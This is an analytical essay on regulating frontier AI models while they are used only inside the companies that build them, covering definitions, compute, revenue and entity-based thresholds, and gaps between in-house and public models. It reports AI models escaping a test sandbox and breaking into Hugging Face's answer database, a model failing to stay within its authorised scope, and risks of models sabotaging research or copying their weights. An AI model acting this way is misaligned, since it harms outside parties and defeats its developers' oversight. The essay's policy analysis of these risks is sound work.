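# Regulating the most capable AI models while they are used only inside the companies that build them

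## What internal deployment is and where it falls in a model's life

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies train such models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their employees often work with a new model for weeks or months before any customer can, which researchers call internal deployment. It can end with a public release or last for the model's whole life. Most rules on AI take effect at release. Since early 2025, several researchers have argued that this is too late for the strongest models.

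### From training to release

A model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training to improve the model's output. The developer saves copies during training, called checkpoints or snapshots. Each is a working model that staff can load, ask questions and compare with earlier copies. In the later phases of training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse certain requests. A model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction is called an agent.

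Testing overlaps with all of this. The developer measures what a checkpoint can do, for example whether it can break into computer systems, and how it behaves when nobody steers it. These tests often run in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the rest of the network. If the results satisfy the company, employees begin to use the model for their own work. Selected partners may get it next, and then the public. A public release usually comes with a system card, in which the developer describes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

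OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a policy statement from November, divides the same path into three stages. In research, the company trains, tests and uses models inside sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use them for "practical work". In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Moving to internal deployment mostly changes which systems a model can reach. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI's employees can then connect a model to more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, and that the risk rises as access grows.

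Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went through the early part of this path at the start of 2026. Its system card has a section on an alignment assessment (a check for aims or behaviour that the developer did not intend) before internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-hour window of stress tests before wide internal use. The first early version then reached employees on 24 February. Anthropic's risk report on the model (2026) is dated 7 April, six weeks later. GPT-4, an older model, spent longer in internal use. It was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, according to the OpenAI system card cited in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025).

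OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearer example of the step from staff to partners. In June 2026 the company gave it first to a small group of vetted partners, at the US government's request, and called this a temporary step towards wider availability, as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported. An executive order issued that month set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to let the government examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that the terms were still unpublished. Because the examination period is counted back from release, a 30-day examination of a model with GPT-4's history would begin after about five months of staff use.

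### The definition and the dispute over "exclusively"

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making an AI system "available for access and usage exclusively within the developing organization". They add that the system must be operational, meaning it performs tasks and produces value, though only for the company that made it. Training does not count because the system is still being built. On a plain reading, safety testing does not count either, because it produces knowledge about the model rather than finished work. A limited release does not count because someone outside the company can use the system.

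The wording comes almost unchanged from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Other definitions differ slightly on who may use the model. Meta, as Pistillo notes, counts only models available exclusively to its own personnel, while Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy allow for a few outside experts given access by the company.

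Charnock and colleagues reject the word "exclusively". They argue that most concerns depend on how much autonomy a model has inside the company and which controls surround it there, regardless of whether the public can also use it. They define internally deployed models by "privileged tasks": AI research, machine learning engineering, the generation of training data, model evaluations, safety research, and the upkeep of core infrastructure. They call models that only the developer can use "unreleased models". They accept that these carry some risks of their own, because outsiders can hardly judge what such a model can do or what a thief could do with it.

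The objection is a good one, and Kwon and Casper's own examples support it. Their paper opens with Anthropic using its programming tool, Claude Code, on its own software, then cites Elon Musk's announcement that Grok would go through more than 100 million posts and videos a day to match users with content. Outsiders can use Claude Code and Grok too. The examples fit the definition only if "system" means the model together with the prompts, tools, data and permissions around it, which is close to how Stix and colleagues use the word. Nobody outside Anthropic can use the set-up that reads Anthropic's private code, even if anyone can pay to use the same model. If "system" has this broader meaning, the two definitions are closer than they look. A legislator would still have to choose between them, because only a duty on in-house systems would continue after the model is released.

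### How an in-house system differs from the public one

Kwon and Casper find three differences between internal and public deployment, in configuration, access and applications. Configuration covers the model's safeguards and permissions. A released model comes with refusal training, content filters and usage limits. Inside the company the users are known employees, so the developer can drop some of these safeguards and gain performance. Researchers there often use helpful-only models, which are trained to comply with any request. A public chatbot should refuse to write a working attack on a piece of software, but the helpful-only version of the same model will try. The in-house system may also have permissions that no customer gets, such as writing to experimental code or starting a training run. One underlying model can therefore produce systems with different risks. Anthropic has sold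 such a pair. TechCentral reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share a model, but that Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards Fable 5 has for general use.

Some employees can change more about a model than customers can. Customers use a metered and logged interface with fixed permissions. Some employees can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every conversation, or connect several models so that one calls on the others. An employee with the right permissions could direct the system towards a harmful goal, deliberately or through careless wording. A single line in the system prompt can change a model's behaviour. Stix and colleagues recall press reports, which an engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI seemed to confirm, that the system prompt of Grok 3 for a time told the model to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Grok 3 was a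 public product, and its users noticed the instruction.

A system's applications are the jobs it does. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an in-house system may work directly on the developer's secrets. It might analyse detailed records of user behaviour to make a service more engaging, or help build the next model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described Claude as playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". By June 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the company's internal code, according to Anthropic figures cited in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

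In April 2025, Stix and colleagues called their own account of in-house safeguards speculative and said there was no public evidence on what permissions internal systems held. Companies have since disclosed part of this information. Anthropic's staff came to use Mythos Preview "quite broadly", with more tools and permissions and less frequent human involvement than earlier models had, according to a passage of the system card reproduced in the forum post *claude mythos preview system card*. But these disclosures are the companies' own accounts, and Kwon and Casper mostly describe what internal systems can have, without surveying what they do have. Weaker refusals also don't always mean weaker oversight. OpenAI, for example, now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

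### Four hard cases

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, using versions of both without guardrails. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database at another company, Hugging Face, that held the answers to the test. Transformer treated this as a case of internal deployment gone wrong. Under Kwon and Casper's definition it probably was not internal deployment, because the models were being tested and did no work for the company. OpenAI's own scheme would class it as research. Charnock and colleagues' definition does not clearly include it either, because it covers models that carry out evaluations, and these models were being evaluated. A duty that begins with internal deployment, narrowly defined, could therefore have missed the break-in, so a rule meant to prevent such accidents has to cover testing explicitly.

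Developers also use models to monitor other models. A monitor reads what an agent does, and often its written reasoning, and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It counts as internally deployed because it does real work and only the company has access to it. Stix and colleagues limit their report to highly advanced systems because small specialised ones rarely pose severe risks, but they make an exception for control monitors. If a small monitor fails, the powerful agent it watches runs unmonitored. A rule that applies only above some threshold of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training) would not cover a small monitor unless it treated the monitor as part of the larger model's safeguards.

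Under Kwon and Casper's definition, a model that a developer shares with a few partner firms is clearly externally deployed, even though the public may learn little more than before. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose who its first GPT-5.6 partners were. Meanwhile, employees can keep using the model with the same permissions and on the same tasks. Internal deployment therefore ends when the first partner logs in if "internal" describes the model, but continues if it describes the in-house system. Outside safety testers are harder to classify. Acharya and Delaney's definition of internal deployment allows for them, and it seems sensible for a rule to do the same, since a company that let in an independent examiner would otherwise count as having released its model.

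The last case is a checkpoint that staff use while training continues. According to the system card that Pistillo quotes, Anthropic gave employees several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in its training for "provisional internal use and evaluation", and a growing number of employees used them. To the extent that they relied on the output, this was internal deployment, even though the model was unfinished. It was also development, since the company was still evaluating what it would later sell. This overlap complicates safety testing because each snapshot has different weights, so a test of one is only indirect evidence about the next.

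### Why there may be no first day

Kwon and Casper point out that a model may move from experiment to everyday reliance as its tasks, permissions and connections steadily widen, without any single event triggering the change. For example, an engineer might try a new checkpoint on one stubborn bug. A week later her team uses it daily, the following month it gets permission to change shared code, and by the end of the quarter the training of the next model depends on scripts it wrote. Any of these moments could count as the start of internal deployment. Customers want a stable product, which forces a developer to release the model in versions. Employees exert less of that pressure, and the company can keep retraining the model on its own code or split it into variants for different teams. In one of the paper's illustrations, a system assessed in January is adjusted daily in February and is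 substantially different by March, although each change looked minor to the company.

Companies can still set an official first day of internal deployment. Anthropic named one for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI requires a review before employees may use a model for practical work. A regulator can check when management gave permission, but that date doesn't show when the company came to depend on the model. It is also only as informative as the tests behind it. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that a team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel during the 24-hour window before internal use and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The most worrying behaviour was found later, through monitoring of internal use. A single check before internal use would therefore not have been enough in this case, though the window delayed the company by only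 a day.

### Why duties usually start at sale

Product safety laws impose duties when a product enters the market, which is reasonable for most products. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards because the main danger is to the buyer, who is not exposed before the sale. A sale also has a date that the authorities can see. Kwon and Casper trace three assumptions in AI regulation to this tradition: that development and deployment are separate phases, that risk comes from use by outsiders, and that obligations begin at market entry.

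Writing about AI risk still often equates deciding to deploy a system with deciding to release it, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) does. Company policy has tended to do the same. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before the company deploys it, and only the top level, "Critical", also brings requirements during development.

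*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, disputes the analogy with consumer goods. It argues that merely possessing a powerful model, or using it in-house, can endanger people who never bought anything. Thieves may steal the weights and put the model to harmful use. Employees may secretly misuse it. The model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers, perhaps while it is still in training. A test just before release comes too late for all three dangers. A company can end the risk from a public service or from staff use by stopping that use, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist, even if nobody is using them.

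METR considered tests before release probably necessary, but it also wanted developers to act earlier. It said they should forecast a model's capabilities before training it and, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. They should also secure the weights, monitor internal use, and publish their policies for unreleased models, with stronger whistleblower protection so that outsiders can trust that companies follow those policies. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens and with nuclear technology, where strict security starts long before anyone uses the product. Kwon and Casper add that American nuclear plants have federal inspectors on site and that drug companies submit trial protocols before they test on people.

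Three months after METR, Stix and colleagues gave reasons to expect that the in-house phase would grow. A company whose models can do the work of scarce researchers may earn more by using them than by selling access, and it may not want competitors to have its best tool. Developers might then release fewer models. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was thin. It consisted of GPT-4's six months in-house, a voice model that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and made available in early 2024, and a software-testing tool that Meta used only on its own platforms. Later events only partly support their expectation. Developers have kept releasing strong models, and where OpenAI has held one back, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, it cites safety and does not mention competition.

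METR's essay cited no case in which a model had harmed an outsider before release. The Hugging Face break-in is such a case. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the break-in in Transformer to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not on board.

### The argument for starting before release

Put together, these points make a case for regulation that begins earlier and covers fewer companies than most AI law. It has six steps:

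1. The gravest new dangers appear first in the most capable models.
2. Only a few companies build such models.
3. Those companies use the models internally before they release them.
4. Serious harm can occur during that internal use.
5. Outsiders see little of what happens there.
6. Rules for these models and companies should therefore apply before release.

The developers accept parts of this. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. But someone could accept every factual claim on the list and still resist the conclusion, which also requires that an authority can write rules for this stage that prevent more harm than they cause. Such rules could slow research or lead to leaked secrets, for example. Kwon and Casper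 think the difficulty is in drawing the boundary between research and use. Exempting too little research would burden harmless experiments, while exempting too much would let a company call its most consequential system an experiment for as long as it liked.

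## Why regulate the most capable models and the few companies that build them

Any rule that applies before a model's release needs a way to identify the models or companies it covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the legal research institute LawAI, describes separate treatment of the most advanced ones as one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government have mostly agreed. They agree much less on how to identify the most advanced models.

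### The case for a narrow target

Dangerous new abilities tend to appear first in the models built with the most computation and engineering. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) worry about models that can act with unprecedented autonomy, deceive users and developers (even during training), and enable large cyberattacks or biological weapons. In July 2025 these abilities were mostly predictions. By November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) could report in *Trust but Verify* that models had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and had entered outside databases without permission. One of the two models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was more capable than any model OpenAI had released.

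Few companies can build such models. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that building one costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms can do it. A small agency can get to know that many companies well. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect technical competence in government to stay scarce even if money is plentiful, so they worry that a rule covering too many models would draw attention away from the worst risks.

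These companies can also afford to comply. Caputo (2025), a working draft on how changes in AI training affect regulation, describes the attraction of putting the burden on the big companies that can best bear it and keeping it away from users. Publishing a safety plan costs little compared with a training run, but delaying a release is expensive even for these companies. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay from mid-2026, Ball writes that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competition reduces their margins. Companies can meet a duty that applies during internal use while their staff keep working with the model, so it won't necessarily delay the release. This is a modest reason to start early.

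A rule limited to the largest developers also spares other companies and users from compliance work. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers the largest developers and avoids burdening smaller ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In early 2025, Texas considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have regulated uses of AI instead. It would have required developers, distributors and all but small business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system with a material effect on a consumer's access to jobs, loans, insurance and the like. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer who asked a chatbot to help draft a job advertisement might have had to write an assessment. These plans and assessments would also have missed dangers that arise in training, such as a tendency to deceive, because users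 can rarely detect them.

### Four ways to draw the line

The most common test for which models to regulate is training compute. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), while California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10^26. Performing 10^26 operations would take about 3,200 years on one chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second, or 23 days on 50,000 such chips. The New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Congress has not passed a comparable law, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

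Compute suits rules that begin before release because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Caputo notes that regulators can track who is buying the hardware and use past trends to roughly predict what a training run of a given size will produce. In California, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained or started to train a model above the compute threshold, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), so a company can qualify without selling a model.

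But compute is only a proxy for danger. The same 10^26 figure appeared in California's earlier bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had tied that amount of compute to catastrophic potential. It was a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Such a model does better on many tasks when it uses more computation at run time (inference compute), which a training threshold doesn't count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

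It is also hard to decide which operations to count. The total could include or exclude the work of generating artificial training data, a run that crashed and restarted, or a failed experiment. If a model keeps learning while people use it, there is no clear line between training and use. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting data curation and any "teacher" model whose output trains a smaller one (distillation). It warns that developers could artificially lower the total if the rules let them leave out repeated work and abandoned branches. Illinois's statute counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards the 10^26-operation threshold, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains.

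California and Illinois use both compute and revenue thresholds. Both reserve their heavier duties for "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Regulators can check revenue against a company's accounts, and most start-ups fall below the threshold. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, particularly for models that stay in-house, because a laboratory funded by investors could train an extremely capable model, use it only for its own research, and have no revenue.

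A third option is to test what models can do and regulate those that pass some mark. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the EU already does a version of this, because the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models rather than by a fixed figure. The Act presumes that models above the 10^25 threshold have these capabilities. The think tank wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop an American definition, based on the capabilities relevant to the risks these laws address. The Trump administration's voluntary testing programme sets no compute figure and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose the models.

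A capability test directly addresses what people worry about, so its problems are practical. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that experts still dispute which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training, when some of the dangers may first arise. They also warn that if the law applies only to companies that find something dangerous, companies have a reason not to look. This incentive would be especially damaging for in-house models, because outsiders mostly know their abilities from the developer's own tests.

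Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the company as a whole, which they call entity-based regulation. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and a legislature could count spending on compute instead. A covered company would be responsible for how it trains, tests, stores, secures and uses its models. It would also be responsible for risks that don't come from any particular model, such as guarding a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it, or quietly abolishing an internal safety body.

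Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug manufacturer, because the danger depends on how its models, staff and security work together. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a pill that has already shipped does not usually become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later. American law therefore regulates many financial firms as firms but approves drugs one at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that knows no secrets about biological weapons and a much weaker model that knows some. Neither is very dangerous alone, but the agent might be if it could consult the weaker model.

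The approach also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model, which is particularly useful where staff use a checkpoint that the company keeps retraining. A covered developer might have to report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is "training, storing, or deploying". Between reports, it might have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capability greatly or add serious risk, whatever it called that decision. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not commit to particular duties, but they mention options ranging from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

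A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its research among several companies. Courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to be conspicuous in an industry with so few members. *California SB 53* (2025) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* already guard their revenue tests against it by defining an affiliate as anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Both laws are hybrids, because a model's compute brings a company under the law but many of the duties concern the company's general conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a hybrid a sensible intermediate step.

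Ball now works for OpenAI, a company that his proposal would cover. He wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as an adviser, and later worked at a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. The think tank's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) announced in June that he would start on 6 July. His team works on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), and Singer, Bateman and colleagues still listed him at OpenAI in November. The paper came out a year before he took the job, so it is not evidence of OpenAI's position.

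### One in-house model under the four tests

A hypothetical developer earned $300 million last year, has budgeted $1.4 billion for AI research this year, and lets only its own staff use its best model. The first round of training ends in January after 6 × 10^25 FLOP. In March the company adds reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which takes another 3 × 10^25 FLOP. In May, without changing the weights, it gives the model an hour instead of a minute to think about each problem and runs many copies in parallel. The model now completes a hacking exercise that it failed in January. More reinforcement learning in July adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

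| Test | January | March | May | July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute, EU (10^25) | Over | Over | Over | Over |
| Compute, Illinois (10^26) | Under, at 6 × 10^25 | Under, at 9 × 10^25 | Under, at 9 × 10^25 | Over, at 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Revenue ($500 million) | Under | Under | Under | Under |
| Tested capability (the hacking exercise) | Fails | Fails | Passes, given an hour | Passes, given an hour |
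| Entity (research spending of $1 billion) | Over | Over | Over | Over |

The model is above the European threshold from the start, leaving aside whether the EU law applies to a model that nobody outside the company uses. Crossing that threshold therefore doesn't alert a regulator to the jump in ability in May. Under the Illinois definition, the company becomes a frontier developer in July, two months after the jump and for an unrelated reason. If that definition counted only the original training run, the company would stay below the line indefinitely. The company never meets the revenue test, so even in July it escapes the heavier duties.

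A capability test would detect the change in May, but only if the tester gave the model as much time as the staff do. Repeating January's test, with a minute per problem, might show no change. Matching the test's conditions to how employees use the model therefore matters more than the date of the test.

The entity test covers this company from 1 January because it plans to spend more than $1 billion this year. Coverage alone would not reveal what happened in May either, but a duty to report new capabilities would, provided the company looked for them. The company might also have to disclose its decision to allow more thinking time, if that counted as a major decision. Of the four triggers, an entity trigger seems to suit in-house models best, though it still needs capability tests. The spending figure determines which companies must run the tests, and the results can determine what further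 precautions those companies must take.

### Objections to a frontier-only focus

The reasons for a narrow target support special rules for the most capable models, but they give little support to the claim that only those models need rules, which Ball and Ramakrishnan explicitly reject. People often confuse these two claims, and separating them makes some common objections easier to judge.

One objection is that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have tended to catch up with the best closed models within months. Someone refused help by a frontier company's model may be able to get it a little later from a downloaded model, after stripping out its refusals. In that case, safeguards at the leading companies delay misuse only briefly. The state laws can cover a developer that trains an open model with more than 10^26 FLOP and makes it accessible in the state. But they leave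 a gap for later developers who reach the same ability with less compute, or who are beyond the reach of American courts.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if highly dangerous abilities spread this way, rules for the frontier companies may not be adequate. They think the rules would still be necessary, because the newest risks would arise at those companies first and somebody has to find out what the next wave of open models will be able to do. They would use the time before those models arrive to make critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of frontier models. They admit they have no very good answer for the models that follow, because strict controls on possessing them would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation.

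I think this reply is enough to defend special rules for the frontier, and it strengthens the case for starting before release. Suppose a company uses a model for six months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and an open model matches it six months after that. A regulator who is told what the model can do when staff start using it has a year to prepare for the open model, instead of the six months left at release. The reply cannot show, however, that frontier rules are sufficient.

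Much of the harm that AI does today also has little to do with frontier models. An insurer's claims software can wrongly reject a patient, a face-recognition program can misidentify someone, and criminals use fairly ordinary tools for identity fraud or to distribute child sexual abuse material. A law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP does not address these harms. But it does not prevent a legislature from dealing with them separately, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that many of the worst uses are already illegal. The harms also need different remedies, since someone whose claim a program has rejected needs a right of appeal, not better protection of a frontier developer's weights. Legislators may still pass a frontier law and feel they have finished with AI. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues for safeguards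 on both public releases and risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors. It seems right to think of early rules this way, as an addition to others.

A more technical objection is that fixed compute thresholds go out of date in two ways. Better methods reduce the compute that a given ability requires. If the requirement hypothetically halved every year, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, far below the American threshold. Compute also gets cheaper, so unremarkable models start to cross the threshold. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP now, but analysts cited by Mondaq project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

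The usual answer is to update the threshold. The AI Act lets the European Commission do this itself by delegated act, and lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Whether the legislature will listen "remains to be seen", according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Letting an agency change the threshold also has risks. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI mentions the fear that agencies will stretch a law far beyond its purpose, or lack the knowledge to update it well. LawAI suggests scheduled reviews with fixed procedures and timelines.

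Because of the revenue test, the heavier duties will fall only on companies with large revenues, even if 200 models cross the 10^26 threshold. But the test does not help with an efficient model that stays below that threshold. A trigger based on research spending should last longer than either, since the leading companies' research budgets change more slowly than their training methods, though Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that it too would need occasional revision.

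The last objection is that rules for frontier companies may protect those companies from competition. A large firm can afford a fixed compliance cost more easily than a smaller competitor can, and it has the lobbyists to help shape the rules. Some leading developers have welcomed these laws. Anthropic supported SB 53. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, on the day the Illinois House passed it, published a governance framework designed to fit the three state laws. Their support may reflect a sincere view of the risks, a wish for one predictable standard, or the hope of keeping rivals out.

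The laws as written would do little to serve the last of these motives. They place no duties on a start-up below the thresholds, and one that crosses the compute threshold without $500 million in revenue avoids the heavier duties. The laws therefore raise costs more for the largest companies than for small competitors. Business groups did not treat SB 53 as a benefit to industry, either. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and three other associations as opposed unless it was amended. This is weak evidence, because late amendments had just been published and some groups may not have updated their positions.

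The objection has more force against stronger forms of regulation. A licence to train or release models could shut out newcomers, while a reporting duty does not. Ball objects to licensing partly because it could leave the best models to groups that are already powerful. Part of the executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. An article in Lawfare acknowledges the fear that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would stifle companies. The proposed safeguards are the body's governance, oversight by a federal agency, and a right of appeal to that agency and then to the courts. A newcomer that grew past the thresholds would have to follow rules that its established competitors had helped to write, so it would have good reason to care how votes within the body were divided.

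## How far internal models run ahead of public ones

How much regulators gain by starting rules at internal use rather than at release depends on the gap between a developer's best in-house model and its best public one. If employees get a new model only a few days before everyone else, the gain is small. But staff may have the better model weeks or months earlier, and it may be far more capable than the public one or only slightly. It often has weaker safeguards. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say companies have many times not deployed internal safeguards. The company can also spend far more computation on running the model than a customer would pay for. A release closes the gap in time, but the differences in safeguards and computation can remain.

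### From staff access to release

The best-known example is GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for six months until March 2023. Claude Mythos Preview is a more recent case with well-documented dates. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 (R&D World, *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*, 2026), six weeks after an early version had reached its staff. Six weeks is a minimum, because a few researchers may already have been using earlier checkpoints.

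Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool, as the newsletter writer thezvi explains in *Claude Mythos*. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Fable 5, with additional safeguards that thezvi describes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The partners waited six weeks for access, and everyone else waited more than three months for a more restricted product.

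Some models never reach the public. An unreleased OpenAI model drew press coverage in May 2026 for its mathematics. In July the public still had no access to it, and OpenAI disclosed that it had pulled the model back over safety concerns, as Transformer reported. OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The full delay for an unreleased model is not yet known, so an average based only on released models leaves these cases out and underestimates how long models stay internal.

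### The lead depends on the test and on the rival

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it published scores showing how far the model was ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, its previous frontier model. The table gives four of these scores, as reported by R&D World, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for comparison.

| Benchmark (% correct) | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 77.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
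| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 82.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 |
| USAMO 2026 (olympiad mathematics) | 97.6 | 42.3 | 95.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.5 | 91.3 | 92.8 |

Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by 55 points on the olympiad problems and by 3 on the science questions, where all the models were already close to full marks. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was publicly available, scored nearly as well as Mythos Preview on the olympiad problems. On programming, Mythos Preview led both models and was 20 points ahead of GPT-5.4.

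The analyst Ramez Naam made a similar point with a broader measure. He compared Mythos with other companies' models and found that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead, which broke Anthropic's trend but did not speed up the field. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, questioned whether the analysis was meaningful, and thezvi, who recounts the exchange in *Claude Mythos #3*, prefers to compare Mythos with earlier Claude models. The better comparison depends on the purpose. An official who wants to know what criminals can already buy should look at the best public model from any company, while one who wants to know how quickly conditions inside Anthropic are changing should look at Anthropic's earlier models.

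Combining many benchmarks into one score avoids having to pick a single test. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes such a score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI. Both use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so a model can get a score without being run on every benchmark. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, as hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so outsiders cannot recompute it.

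### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, which had argued in 2025 for safety measures before release, got a much closer look. It worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It saw scores for unreleased models, training compute, measures of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, spending on AI agents, and internal staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key employees, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's report at length. Anthropic turned down a few requests as too sensitive. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though developers supply it with model access and tokens (the units of text companies use to measure usage), according to KSL's *Anthropic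 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The data included three recent, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR knew them as Model 2, which finished training in July, Model 3, which finished in August or September, and Model 4, which finished in September or October. In METR's main measurement, AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

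Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. There are good reasons for this range to be wider than the statistical one. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. But Infobae reports that METR warned the figure could prove too low if automation spreads to more research tasks.

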